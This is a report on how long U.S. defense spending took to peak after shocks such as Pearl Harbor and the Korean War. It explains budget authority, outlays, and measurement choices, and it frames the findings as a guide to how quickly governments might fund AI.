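# How long governments take to reach peak spending after a shock, and what that implies for AI budgets

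## How public money is voted and spent, and how the delay is measured

Governments sometimes raise spending on defense or technology steeply after a shock, such as an attack, an invasion or a rival's success, but the increase takes time. Past surges are the closest thing to evidence on whether governments would take months, two years or eight years to fully fund artificial intelligence (AI) if its returns came to look decisive for the economy or for military power. In this report, a surge is a steep rise in one category of state spending above its earlier level, and the trigger is the dated event from which the delay is measured.

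Most of the record comes from four American cases. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, brought the United States into the Second World War after it had already begun to rearm. North Korea's invasion of the South on June 25, 1950, ended several years of small postwar defense budgets. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, prompted the United States to create the space agency NASA and later to join the race to the Moon. Al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington on September 11, 2001, led to long wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

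These surges took from under two years to most of a decade to peak after the trigger. Part of that spread reflects real differences in timing, and part comes from the choice of starting event and budget series. The choice of series matters because "spending" can mean money that Congress has voted, agencies have committed or the Treasury has paid, and these can peak years apart.

### From request to payment

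The regular budget process is slow to fund a purchase such as a new tank. According to the White House's *Budget Concepts* (2026), the president normally sets guidelines for a budget by late spring, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB, the president's budget staff) works through the agencies' requests until late December, and the proposal goes to Congress by the first Monday in February. The fiscal year, the government's accounting year, starts that October 1. If the Army first asks for the tank in the spring, it must wait about sixteen months before it may sign a contract, even if Congress acts on time. Since 1977 Congress has enacted every regular appropriations bill by October 1 for only three fiscal years (1989, 1995 and 1997). When it misses the date, it usually passes a stopgap called a continuing resolution. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, the nonpartisan budget analysts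 who work for Congress) explains that this typically gives agencies the previous year's amounts, so a planned increase has to wait.

When a need is too urgent to wait for the next round of annual appropriations bills, Congress can pass a supplemental appropriation, which adds money to the regular bills. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, Congress enacted four laws with supplemental appropriations in 2020 in response to the coronavirus pandemic.

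On either route, Congress votes on budget authority, the legal permission to commit money, rather than on how much the government will pay out in a year. Most of the authority for defense comes from appropriations, laws that let agencies commit the government to pay up to a stated sum for a stated purpose. An authorization act, which sets up or continues a program, normally comes first but makes no money available (Coipuram 2006, *Defense Authorization and Appropriations Bills*, a Congressional Research Service reference list). The Army still needs an appropriation before it can legally commit the dollar.

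Once the appropriation is law, OMB releases the money in portions, usually by quarter, so the Army does not run out before the year ends. When the Army signs a contract with a manufacturer, it makes a binding promise to pay, called an obligation. The money becomes an outlay only when the Treasury pays the manufacturer.

The gap between obligation and payment is one to three weeks for salaries, but it can be years for a tank, because the government requests the full price at the start and the factory needs time to build. Budget officials call this policy full funding. Congress approves enough money in the first year to complete a given number of items, even if delivery takes several more years. This makes lawmakers consider the whole cost before they commit and keeps agencies from spending money on half a project that a later Congress might not finish. In the extreme case of an aircraft carrier,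 the final outlays may come a decade after the vote, according to the Department of Defense's *National Defense Budget Estimates for FY 2025* (2024).

The Department of Defense plans with outlay rates, the percentages of one year's budget authority that the Treasury pays out in that year and each later year. The rates below are the department's, rounded, and year 1 is the year of the vote.

| Account | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Later |
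|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army personnel | 80 | 20 | – | – | – |
| Air Force research and development | 45 | 40 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Air Force missiles | 14 | 33 | 22 | 15 | 16 |
| Army weapons and tracked vehicles | 4 | 32 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Navy shipbuilding | 4 | 22 | 22 | 19 | 34 |

By the end of the third year, the Treasury has paid out about two thirds of the money for Army vehicles and a little under half of the money for ships. Military surges draw heavily on slow accounts like these. The lag is much smaller for the federal budget as a whole. The White House expects 81 percent of outlays in 2027 to come from authority granted for the same year, because benefits such as Social Security, along with interest on the debt, are paid almost as soon as the authority exists.

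These are planning rates from 2024. Payments may well be faster in a war economy, where factories run day and night, but they can also be slower in new programs. Sunshine (1998), in *An Analysis of CBO's Outlay Estimates for Appropriation Bills, Fiscal Years 1993-1997*, found that new or rapidly expanding programs in civilian agencies frequently spent their money later than expected. Military base closures caused a similar problem in defense. CBO had no track record for closures, so it used the rates for military construction. Payments ran well behind those rates in the first years, then grew quickly before anyone had corrected the estimates. A surge is essentially a rapidly expanding program, so forecasts of its early outlays may be unreliable.

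The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO’s Waterfall Model for Projecting Discretionary Spending, February 2024* (2024) adds up the outlays that each year's authority produces in that year and in later ones. Suppose Congress votes $100 million, $200 million and $100 million in successive years, then nothing. Suppose the money goes out at the rates Sunshine uses to illustrate a construction account, which are 20, 40, 30 and 10 percent over four years. Outlays then run $20 million, $80 million, $130 million, $110 million, $50 million and $10 million. Authority peaks in the second year and outlays peak in the third, and the Treasury is still paying three years after the last vote.

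### Three measures of the delay

Time to first money, the shortest of the three measures, is the number of days or months from the trigger to the enactment of the first appropriation in response. The figure is exact because a law has a date. But it is easy to read too much into it, since the first appropriation may be small and none of the money has been paid out on the day it becomes law.

The time to half the rise says more about speed. Call B the level of spending in the last fiscal year that the trigger could not have changed much, and P the level at the peak. Halfway is then

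(B + P) ÷ 2

and the measure runs from the trigger to the middle of the first fiscal year in which spending reaches that level.

The time to peak is the figure people usually have in mind when they ask how long a surge took:

time to peak = midpoint of the peak fiscal year − date of the trigger

The last two measures have an error of half a year either way, because long budget series are annual and the highest rate of spending could have come in any month of the peak year. That error hardly matters for a delay of eight years, but a measured delay of one and a half years could be anywhere from one year to two.

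The midpoint of a fiscal year (FY) depends on the calendar the government was using. The United States names a fiscal year for the calendar year in which it ends. Until 1976 the fiscal year ran from July 1 to June 30, so FY1942 began in July 1941, five months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Since FY1977 it has run from October 1 to September 30. The White House's *Introduction to the Historical Tables* (2026) notes that the quarter between the two calendars, July to September 1976, is recorded separately. The midpoint is January 1 of the named year under the old calendar and April 1 under the new one. If a trigger occurred on October 1, 1960, and spending peaked in FY1964, the midpoint is January 1, 1964, and the time to peak is 3.25 years. The true figure could be anywhere from 2.75 to 3.75 years, because the peak could have come at any point in the fiscal year.

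Two of the four triggers fell at the end of a fiscal year. North Korea invaded five days before FY1950 closed, and the September 2001 attacks came nineteen days before FY2001 closed. Both fiscal years were therefore almost entirely peacetime, and each can serve as the earlier level B. But emergency money that Congress votes in those last days can count toward the same fiscal year, even though the year's midpoint came before the event. Coipuram lists such a vote in September 2001, so anyone using FY2001 authority as the earlier level has to subtract that money first.

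### Current dollars, constant dollars and share of GDP

The unit can move the peak as well. Current dollars are the sums that Congress voted or the Treasury paid at the time. Constant dollars strip out inflation by restating every year at the prices of one base year. The conversion uses a deflator, a price index set to 100 in the base year:

constant dollars = current dollars ÷ deflator × 100

The Department of Defense gives an example of adjusting for inflation. Its budget authority for FY2005 was $483.9 billion, which the FY2005 deflator of 62.02 (FY2025 = 100) converts to $780.2 billion at FY2025 prices. Changing the base year rescales the whole series without moving the peak, but changing the price index can move it, because the Pentagon's index includes military pay and fuel while the index for the whole economy follows other prices.

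The last unit is spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything the country produces in a year. This share can fall while spending rises if the economy grows faster.

An invented surge shows all three units disagreeing. The trigger comes on the last day of year 1, and the amounts are in billions.

| Year | Spending, current dollars | Deflator | Spending, constant dollars | GDP, current dollars | Share of GDP |
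|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 50.0 | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 101 | 89.1 | 1,050 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 98 | 104 | 94.2 | 1,180 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 100 | 110 | 90.9 | 1,300 | 7.7% |
| 5 | 80 | 113 | 70.8 | 1,380 | 5.8% |

The spending peaks in year 2 as a share of GDP, in year 3 in constant dollars and in year 4 in current dollars, so the time to peak for the same surge is half a year, one and a half years or two and a half years. The time to half the rise is half a year in every column. This consistency is the main reason to report it. Spending in a surge often rises steeply and then levels off, so the small differences between units can change the year of the peak without changing when the steep rise happens.

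Real budgets also peak in different years depending on the measure. In the defense figures that Coipuram reprints, budget authority during the 1980s buildup under President Reagan peaked in FY1985 in constant dollars and in FY1990 in current dollars. Outlays peaked in FY1987 in constant dollars and in FY1989 in current dollars. The same buildup can therefore look quick or slow, depending on the measure chosen. The difference was smaller for the Vietnam War, when outlays peaked in FY1968 in constant dollars and in FY1969 in current dollars.

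For the cases that follow, this report uses budget authority where it is available, with outlays beside it, and constant dollars where a source supplies them. Budget authority comes first because it shows when the political decision was made, and the question about AI is largely how soon a legislature would be willing to commit the money. Outlays show when that money reaches factories and laboratories, which matters just as much to anyone waiting for the results.

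Budget authority is an imperfect measure. The White House cautions that it is "not strictly additive" across programs or, in many cases, across years, because a sum for warships may cover many years of work while a sum for salaries covers one. Congress also grants some authority that it does not expect anyone to use, such as standby permission to borrow. The White House's tables of budget authority begin in 1976, and the defense series in Coipuram begins in FY1945, so only outlays are available to measure the surge after Pearl Harbor.

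## Two different peaks in the Korean War surge

After North Korea invaded the South on June 25, 1950, the defense funding Congress approved took about a year and a half to peak, and the Treasury's defense payments took about two and a half years. The two peaks fall in different fiscal years in the national defense figures that Coipuram reprints. The amounts are in billions.

| Fiscal year | Budget authority, current dollars | Outlays, current dollars | Budget authority, FY2005 dollars | Outlays, FY2005 dollars |
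|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 16.5 | 13.7 | 187.2 | 170.3 |
| 1951 | 57.8 | 23.6 | 488.8 | 261.0 |
| 1952 | 67.5 | 46.1 | 594.3 | 451.0 |
| 1953 | 56.9 | 52.8 | 522.8 | 497.7 |
| 1954 | 38.7 | 49.3 | 383.5 | 473.3 |
| 1955 | 32.9 | 42.7 | 326.7 | 408.1 |

Budget authority was highest in FY1952, whose midpoint is January 1, 1952, so its time to peak is 1.5 years. Outlays were highest in FY1953, so their time to peak is 2.5 years. Adjusting for inflation does not change either peak year.

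Most of the rise in authority came almost at once. The share that Congress voted in FY1951 alone was

(57.8 − 16.5) ÷ (67.5 − 16.5) = 41.3 ÷ 51.0 = 81 percent

or 74 percent in constant dollars. FY1951 began six days after the invasion, so Congress agreed to about four fifths of the eventual increase within roughly a year. Over the same year outlays made only a quarter of their eventual rise, $9.9 billion out of $39.1 billion. Someone who looked only at payments in the summer of 1951 would have badly underestimated the buildup.

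The same lag appears in the time to half the rise. Budget authority passed its halfway level of $42.0 billion in FY1951, half a year after the trigger by the midpoint rule. Outlays passed theirs, about $33 billion, a year later, in FY1952.

### The votes, from September 1950 to October 1951

The regular FY1951 defense bill was still before Congress when the war began, and the war hardly changed it. Coipuram lists a request of $13.0 billion and a final sum just below that. President Harry Truman later gave the starting figure as $13.3 billion, which included nearly $1 billion of authority from earlier years.

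Congress put the war money into supplemental appropriations instead. Time magazine reported that the House passed the first of them in late summer by 311 votes to 1. The bill included $11.6 billion for the military, along with $4 billion in military aid for allies that Truman (1950) requested on August 1 in *Letter to the Speaker Transmitting Supplemental Estimate of Appropriations for Military Assistance*. Truman signed it on September 27, making the time to first money 94 days. Even this emergency law put a good deal of money into accounts that spend slowly. The act gave the Army an extra $1.4 billion for ordnance (weapons and ammunition) and an extra $193 million for pay (U.S. Congress, 1950).

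On December 1 Truman asked for another $16.8 billion for the military. He signed the resulting law on January 6, 1951 (Truman Library, 1950). In his budget message of January 15, he estimated that Congress had added $28.7 billion to the Defense Department's FY1951 funding in six months (Truman Library, 1951). He expected to need $10 billion more that year but asked for less. In his letter of April 30, he put the total already enacted or recommended for FY1951 at $47.6 billion (Truman Library, 1951). Subtracting the initial $13.3 billion leaves about $34 billion in supplementals, more than two and a half times the regular bill.

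The money for FY1952 came through the ordinary budget process. Truman gave Congress a tentative figure of $60 billion in January and requested $60.7 billion in April, including $4.5 billion for military construction that still needed authorization. Congress did not finish the regular defense bill until October, more than three months into the fiscal year.

| Date | Step | Defense Department money, billions | Days after the invasion |
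|---|---|---|---|
| September 27, 1950 | Truman signs the first supplemental | about 11.7 | 94 |
| December 1, 1950 | Truman requests a second | 16.8 | 159 |
| January 6, 1951 | Truman signs the second supplemental | about 17 | 195 |
| January 15, 1951 | Truman gives a tentative FY1952 total | 60 | 204 |
| April 30, 1951 | Truman sends the FY1952 request | 60.7 | 309 |
| October 18, 1951 | Truman signs the regular FY1952 act | 55.2 | 480 |

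These sums cover the Defense Department. Coipuram's annual series is broader, because national defense also includes nuclear weapons, so its totals are higher.

The dates show, in more detail than the annual series, that Truman had settled on roughly the peak budget within seven months of the invasion, and that the largest single law followed at sixteen months. The measured 1.5 years is therefore fair for the votes but overstates how long the administration took to decide. The regular route was also slower. Congress took 36 days to enact the December request and 171 days to enact the April one, though the April request was far larger and Congress may have felt less hurry.

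### Was China's entry a second trigger?

In late November 1950 China sent troops into Korea on a large scale. If that attack, rather than the North Korean one, drove the buildup, the time to peak should be measured from five months later. It would then fall to about 1.1 years for budget authority and 2.1 years for outlays.

One way to test this is to sort the money by when the government began planning to spend it. The Defense Department's budget authority rose by $47.4 billion between the regular FY1951 bill and the FY1952 request.

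- About $11.7 billion, or 25 percent, was already law before the Chinese attack.
- Another $16.8 billion, or 35 percent, was in the request that Truman sent on December 1, a few days after the attack.
- The remaining $18.9 billion, or 40 percent, came later.

Officials had been preparing the December request before China attacked, Truman told Congress, according to the Truman Library text, even though it looks like a response to the attack. He had little reason to invent this, since blaming China for the whole sum would have been the easier argument. Before the first supplemental had become law, George Mahon, who spoke for the House Appropriations Committee, warned colleagues that the military would soon want another $10 billion, according to Time. His warning gives Truman's account some independent support, but $10 billion is well short of the $16.8 billion requested, and the sources do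 not explain the difference.

China's entry probably accounts for much of the last 40 percent. In the December message, Truman said the goal before the attack had been 2.8 million men and women in uniform by June 1951, and warned that the country now had to "raise our sights." Six weeks later the goal was nearly 3.5 million.

The Chinese attack enlarged a surge that was already well under way. The halfway point of the rise in budget authority from $13.3 billion to $60.7 billion was $37.0 billion, and the money already voted or in preparation before the attack came to $41.8 billion. This suggests that the June invasion explains the time to half the rise. Its role in the time to peak is less certain. Without China's entry, the FY1952 request might have been no larger than the FY1951 total, and authority could have peaked only half a year after the invasion. China's entry may have made the surge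 look slower by making its second year bigger.

### Why authority fell while production rose

In FY1953 authority fell by $10.6 billion and outlays rose by $6.7 billion. The war was still going on, and the military's targets had gone up. In January 1952 Truman was planning for 21 Army divisions and 143 Air Force wings, up from 18 divisions and 95 wings in the FY1952 request.

Truman explained in his *Annual Budget Message to the Congress* (Truman Library, 1952) that he could ask for less because Congress had already voted a large part of the money for the expansion. An army that doubles in size needs a second set of tanks, but it buys that set only once. After Congress votes the money, budget authority can fall even though the factories have barely started production.

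The figures for major procurement (aircraft, ships, tanks, ammunition and similar equipment) illustrate this. They are in billions of dollars. FY1951 spending is actual, and the later figures are Truman's estimates and proposals from January 1952.

| Major procurement | FY1951 | FY1952 | FY1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New authority | 22.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| Spending | 4.3 | 13.0 | 20.0 |
| Unpaid authority built up since July 1950 | 17.7 | 34.1 | 35.8 |

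By the end of FY1952 the government would have about $34 billion of procurement authority that it had not yet paid out. This was enough to cover twenty months of payments at the rate Truman planned for FY1953, even with no new equipment funding from Congress. The true balance was probably a little larger, because some early payments were for prewar contracts.

Procurement also accounts for most of the planned fall in authority. Truman proposed $9.3 billion less for the military services in FY1953 than in FY1952, and $6.9 billion of that cut was in equipment other than aircraft. Authority for aircraft barely changed, and authority for military personnel rose. Pay is spent almost as soon as it is authorized, so a larger force needs a larger appropriation each year. In FY1951 the government spent $7.2 billion on personnel against $8.2 billion of new authority, while new authority for procurement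 was about five times spending.

Truman's explanation covers only part of the fall, because Congress made further cuts. The regular defense bill was $55.2 billion in FY1952. For FY1953, Coipuram lists a request of $49.0 billion and a final sum of $44.3 billion. On those figures, the lower request accounts for $6.2 billion of the drop and Congress's cuts for the other $4.7 billion.

Truman's August 1952 budget review (Truman Library, 1952) shows that spending followed appropriations only loosely. He lowered his forecast of FY1953 military spending, including military aid to allies, by $6.3 billion, partly because of the smaller appropriations and partly because a work stoppage in the steel industry had slowed military production. He expected the rate of spending to peak late in FY1953. If he was right, outlays peaked in the first half of 1953, between two and a half and three years after the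 invasion, and the 2.5 years from the annual series is slightly too short.

Outlays also fell slowly. In FY1954 authority was 43 percent below its peak, but outlays were only 7 percent below theirs. In that year and the next, the Treasury paid out about $10 billion a year more than Congress voted.

The surge affected the economy before the Treasury paid for it. In his January 1951 message (Truman Library), Truman pointed out that firms start to bid for workers and materials as soon as they sign contracts, even if the government does not pay for a year or more. Prices can therefore rise long before outlays do. The date of the contracts is a better guide than either peak to when a surge starts to pull resources away from other uses.

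### What made the speed possible

The administration already had an argument for a large buildup when the war began. Between February and April 1950, State and Defense Department officials wrote NSC-68, a report for the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy. The report called for a rapid buildup against the Soviet Union. According to Poole (1998), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, the officials left out a cost estimate but agreed informally that the military budget should grow from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion.

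On April 12 Truman sent the report back for further study instead of acting on it, because he wanted to know what it would cost. The committee assigned to the study aimed to have rough estimates by August 1. On May 4 he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. In March the Secretary of Defense had set a planning ceiling of $12.2 billion for the three services in FY1952. The administration did ask for an extra $350 million in late April, but that was less than 3 percent of the budget. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who had backed the report, later doubted that a large expansion would have happened without the attack on South Korea.

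NSC-68 deserves only part of the credit for the speed. Officials had not finished turning it into programs with costs when the invasion came, so Congress had no finished plan to vote on. On July 3 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, agreed on force goals that did not yet reflect the war. Poole lists 10 Army divisions and 58 Air Force wings for FY1952, far fewer than the FY1952 request later covered. NSC-68 did provide a case for a much larger military that senior officials had already read and debated. The informal spending range behind it was also a fairly good guide to what followed. The $41.8 billion voted or in preparation before the Chinese attack lies in the middle of that range, though the FY1952 request is well above it.

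The timing also helped, because Congress was in session and still working on the FY1951 budget, so it could add a supplemental within weeks of finishing the regular bill.

Outlays could start to rise before new factories were ready because the country still had much of what it had built for the Second World War. By January 1952 the Navy had brought more than 160 warships back from its reserve fleet, according to the Truman Library text of that month's budget message. The services also called up 520,000 reservists in the first ten months. But complex new equipment took a long time to build. The United States delivered fewer weapons to its allies than planned over the first eighteen months, partly because of this delay and partly because the weapons were needed in Korea.

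## Pearl Harbor and the rearmament that began before it

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, American defense outlays took about one year to complete half of their eventual rise and about three years to peak. But the United States had been rearming since the fall of France in June 1940. Counted from then, outlays took two and a half years to reach the halfway point and four and a half years to peak.

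These are the national defense outlays in Coipuram, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Outlays, current dollars | Outlays, FY2005 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7 | 30.0 |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 97.9 |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 329.7 |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 806.5 |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 1,055.0 |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 1,202.4 |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 647.7 |

FY1941 ended five months before the attack, so it serves as the earlier level. Halfway is then

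(6.4 + 83.0) ÷ 2 = $44.7 billion

Outlays passed that level in FY1943, whose midpoint is 1.1 years after the attack, and peaked in FY1945, whose midpoint is 3.1 years after it. Measuring outlays in constant dollars gives the same two fiscal years.

The peak is rather flat. FY1944 outlays were within 5 percent of the FY1945 figure in current dollars. In his *Annual Budget Message*, Roosevelt (1945) also counted the net outlays of government corporations, chiefly the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender that paid for many war plants. His total was slightly higher for FY1944, at $89.7 billion, than for FY1945, at $89.0 billion, which would shorten the time to peak to 2.1 years. But his FY1945 figure was an estimate made halfway through the year, so it is weak evidence against the later peak.

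Roosevelt's breakdown by type, again in billions, is more informative than either total.

| War spending | FY1941 | FY1942 | FY1943 | FY1944 | FY1945 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, bases and other construction | 2.2 | 7.6 | 12.7 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Munitions, including ships | 2.3 | 12.7 | 42.3 | 55.6 | 53.8 |
| Pay, food and other | 2.2 | 8.0 | 20.1 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| Total | 6.7 | 28.3 | 75.1 | 89.7 | 89.0 |

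Construction spending peaked about one year after the attack, and munitions spending about two years after. Spending on pay was still rising in the third year, because the services had more people overseas and paid them more. A single time-to-peak figure for total spending therefore combines a fast investment program with the running costs of a force that kept growing. That figure also depends on how long the war lasted. Japan surrendered in August 1945, six weeks after FY1945 ended, and outlays halved in FY1946.

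### Why the clock could start in 1940

The outbreak of war in Europe in September 1939 did little for American defense budgets. In the eight months between Germany's attacks on Poland and on France, according to the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the United States took no further decisive steps to rearm. As late as April 1940 the House of Representatives seemed ready to cut the War Department's request for FY1941 by 9.5 percent. (The War Department ran the Army, which then included the air force.)

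That reluctance ended within weeks. The Army Chief of Staff's *Biennial Reports* date the end of tight budgets to Germany's successes in Western Europe in May 1940, and describe the following fiscal year as one of "ready appropriation of billions." France signed an armistice on June 22, 1940, eight days before FY1940 closed. Roosevelt's cumulative totals for the war program start at about the same time, on July 1, 1940.

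By the summer of 1941 Congress was paying for a mass army. The *First Supplemental National Defense Appropriation Act, 1942* (1941) provided $443 million that August for Army clothing and personal equipment alone, about a quarter of all U.S. defense spending in FY1940.

In his first wartime budget message, sent to Congress on January 7, 1942, Roosevelt reported that the defense program had grown from $29 billion on January 3, 1941, to $75 billion a year later. The Congressional Research Service report *Initial Federal Budget Response to the 1941 Attack on Pearl Harbor* (Keith, 2001) quotes the increase as $45 billion, but the copy of the message in Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau's *Diary, Book 483* (1942) has $46 billion, which fits the two totals better.

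Nearly all of that increase probably dates from before the attack, because only the last four weeks of the period came after it. Congress had not voted all of it, because Roosevelt's total included recommendations still awaiting a vote, along with appropriations, permission to sign contracts and commitments by government corporations. But agencies had already committed all but $24 billion of the $75 billion, and war spending was running at $2 billion a month, about four times the average for FY1941. Because payments lag behind contracts, most of that spending must have come from money provided before the attack.

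Counting from June 22, 1940, makes FY1940 the earlier level and lowers the halfway point to $42.4 billion. Outlays still passed that point in FY1943, so the time taken to reach it changes only because the starting date does.

| Defense outlays | From the fall of France | From Pearl Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Time to half the rise | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Time to peak | 4.5 years | 3.1 years |

Using the earlier trigger adds about a year and a half to both measures. That lengthens the time to peak by roughly half and more than doubles the time to reach half the rise, so using the half-rise measure does not avoid the problem of a disputed trigger.

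### How much the attack added

Outlays were already rising steeply on December 7, 1941, and would have kept rising for some time without an attack as the Treasury paid for contracts signed earlier. Rising outlays therefore don't show whether a new event changed anything. How quickly the government approved money is a better test, since that can change within weeks.

The running totals of the war program allow a rough version of this test. *America's Huge Budget*, a newspaper report on the January 1944 budget, put the program at $344 billion from June 1940 to December 1943. Roosevelt's 1945 message put it at $392 billion by June 1945, which is $48 billion more.

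| Period | Added to the program | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| June 1940 to January 3, 1941 | 29 | 4 to 5 |
| January 1941 to January 3, 1942 | 46 | 3.8 |
| January 1942 to December 1943 | 269 | 11.2 |
| January 1944 to June 1945 | 48 | 2.7 |

The first two rows include some money that Congress had not yet voted, so the true pace before the attack was a little lower.

Approvals rose in two steps. After the fall of France, they jumped from the low level of FY1940 to about $4 billion a month and stayed near that level through 1941. After Pearl Harbor, they nearly tripled. These steps are not visible in outlays, which rose throughout. On this evidence, the fall of France began the surge and accounts for perhaps a third of its peak, and the rest followed the attack and the declarations of war.

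If Congress had kept approving money at the 1941 pace, outlays would eventually have approached $46 billion a year. That is close to the halfway level on either count, but not much more than half of the wartime peak. The calculation is crude, and the pace might well have risen even without Pearl Harbor as the war in Europe went on.

Still, Pearl Harbor has a stronger claim to be a separate trigger than China's entry into the Korean War. More than half of the Korean War buildup was already law or in preparation when China entered, whereas the American war program was only about a fifth of its eventual size at the start of 1942. In his *Annual Message to Congress* of January 6, 1942, Roosevelt said that the country had so far devoted 15 percent of its national income to defense and would devote more than half in the coming fiscal year.

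The count from June 1940 measures how long a country with a small army took to reach full war spending after a grave warning, while the count from December 1941 measures how quickly a country already rearming could expand once nobody disputed the need. Roosevelt told Congress in January 1942 that industry could now convert "with greater speed and less hardship" because the factories were better equipped than before. Anyone who says that spending took one year to complete half its rise should also mention the eighteen months of preparation that came first.

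### The first votes after the attack

The first defense appropriation that Roosevelt signed after Pearl Harbor was already in Congress before the attack. House subcommittees took testimony on it on seven days in November (House Appropriations Committee, *Third Supplemental National Defense Appropriation Bill for 1942*, 1941). Cannon submitted the committee's report on December 3 (*Third supplemental national defense appropriation bill, 1942*, 1941), and the House passed the bill on December 5 by 310 votes to 5 (Voteview, *77th Congress > House > Vote 76*).

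The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on December 12, after the attack. The Harvard Crimson's *U. S. Has Midway, Wake* (1941) carried a United Press dispatch that called it "America's first wartime money bill" and gave the sum as $10.57 billion. Keith describes the amounts as relatively modest and says the administration had asked for them earlier. He is persuasive on the timing but less so on the size, because the bill was larger than all defense outlays in FY1941. The Senate may have enlarged it in the week after the attack, in which case part of the sum would count as a response to the attack.

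| Date | Step | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1941 | Roosevelt signs the third supplemental for FY1942 | 10 |
| December 23, 1941 | Roosevelt signs a small act for needs outside the military | 16 |
| January 30, 1942 | Roosevelt signs the fourth supplemental | 54 |
| February 7, 1942 | Roosevelt signs the regular Navy act for FY1943 | 62 |
| March 5, 1942 | Roosevelt signs the fifth supplemental | 88 |
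| April 28, 1942 | Roosevelt signs the sixth supplemental | 142 |
| July 2, 1942 | Roosevelt signs the regular Army act for FY1943 | 207 |

The act of December 23, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 371* (1941), was not a planned response either. It included $150 million for community facilities under the heading of defense public works.

The fourth supplemental was the first significant appropriation to follow Roosevelt's wartime requests. It gave $9.0 billion to the Army Air Corps and $1.5 billion to the Army for ordnance. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fourth supplemental national defense appropriation bill* (1942) describes the plan behind it as a $12.5 billion Army airplane program. The time from the attack to first money is therefore 54 days, forty fewer than after the invasion of South Korea. Counting the December 17 act would cut it to ten days, but that act came so quickly mostly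 because of a month of work before the attack.

The regular appropriations bills also moved quickly. Congress finished the Navy's FY1943 bill almost five months before the fiscal year began, and the Army's became law one day after it began. During the Korean buildup, by contrast, the regular defense bill for FY1952 was more than three months late.

### Why Congress gave no blank check

When Congress declared war, it pledged "all of the resources of the country," but the pledge committed no money. Keith found that Roosevelt did not ask for unlimited spending power and Congress did not offer it. The president kept requesting specific amounts, and Congress kept appropriating them to named accounts.

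Those accounts varied widely in size. The Navy act of February 1942 set aside $2,000 for the Naval War College and $39,000 for the care of lepers on Guam. It also gave $4.0 billion to a single account for building replacement warships and their machinery, and $2.9 billion to naval ordnance. Accounts that large left the Navy a good deal of freedom over what to buy, even though Congress had appropriated the money for specific purposes.

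Congress was willing to loosen other controls. The First War Powers Act, which Roosevelt signed on December 18, 1941, let him move functions from one agency to another. But the agency that took over a function still had to spend the money on the purpose Congress had approved, unless Congress decided otherwise.

Roosevelt said he could not predict the war's cost, and he planned to publish only total appropriations and expenditures to keep military plans secret. He therefore asked for a first installment of $13.6 billion for FY1943 and warned Congress that large supplemental requests would follow.

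Unlimited authority to spend would probably have saved Roosevelt little time. Congress was passing large defense bills every few weeks, and agencies still had $24 billion uncommitted. Roosevelt tied the later requests to the country's progress toward "the maximum use of productive capacity," which suggests that factories, materials and skilled workers were now a tighter limit than funding. Even so, defense outlays in FY1943 came to $66.7 billion, compared with the roughly $53 billion of war spending through the regular budget that he had expected in January 1942.

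### The peak year for appropriations

Wartime budget documents suggest, but do not firmly establish, that appropriations peaked in FY1944. Roosevelt said in January 1945 that total appropriations and authorizations had peaked that year at $128 billion. War purposes accounted for $120 billion of that, and the war figure fell to $85 billion in FY1945. If so, spending authority peaked 2.1 years after Pearl Harbor and 3.5 years after the fall of France. That timing also matches the administration's intention. British Official Wireless, in *Waging War*, reported in January 1943 that Roosevelt had presented the FY1944 budget as the "maximum programme for waging war."

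These totals include reappropriations, which are funds that Congress had voted in an earlier year and voted again because agencies had not yet committed them, so the same dollar can count in two years. Budget tables published by the United States Government (1945) leave reappropriations out. They show $90.7 billion of appropriations for the main war agencies in FY1944 and $47.5 billion in FY1945. This confirms that the peak came before FY1945, but FY1942 or FY1943 could have been higher than FY1944.

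The running totals suggest that one of them was. The program grew by $269 billion between January 1942 and December 1943. Even if all of the new FY1944 money was law by then, that leaves

269 − 91 = $178 billion

for the second half of FY1942 and the whole of FY1943. If neither year had exceeded FY1944, the two together could have reached at most $182 billion. But the $178 billion excludes everything Congress voted for FY1942 before January, and the third supplemental alone would push the sum past $182 billion. So at least one of the earlier years probably saw more new money than FY1944.

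That conclusion is only probable because the categories do not match exactly. The running totals include commitments by the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, and the $90.7 billion leaves out some authority to sign contracts before funds were appropriated.

FY1942 is a serious candidate for the peak year, since the three supplementals of early 1942 all added to that year's appropriations. Acquisition Talk's blog post *AAF budget execution during WWII* (2019) calculates that the Army Air Forces' budget authority grew 124-fold between FY1940 and FY1942. But the money is hard to assign to individual years, because the sixth supplemental merged new Army funds with unspent balances from FY1940 and FY1941. And if FY1942 was the peak, the midpoint rule would give a time to peak of 25 days, which is too short to be meaningful because Congress voted so much of the money between January and June.

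Appropriations peaked no later than FY1944, at least a year before outlays peaked in the standard series. New money probably peaked one or two years earlier than that.

Contracts and payments could not keep up with authority on that scale. According to Acquisition Talk, the air forces' authority grew 124-fold while their obligations grew 23-fold. The post quotes Irving Holley, who argues in his official history of Army aircraft buying that in wartime, outstanding contracts are often a better guide to production than appropriations or payments. Even contracts can overstate what the government will buy, because it may cancel them. The air forces' unpaid contracts fell from $15.3 billion at the end of June 1945 to about $5 billion by November, largely because of cancellations.

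The war program as a whole had $100 billion in unpaid contracts when FY1944 began. Because so much was already on order, Congress could cut the War Department's new appropriations from $59.0 billion in FY1944 to $15.4 billion in FY1945, while Roosevelt expected munitions spending to fall by only 3 percent.

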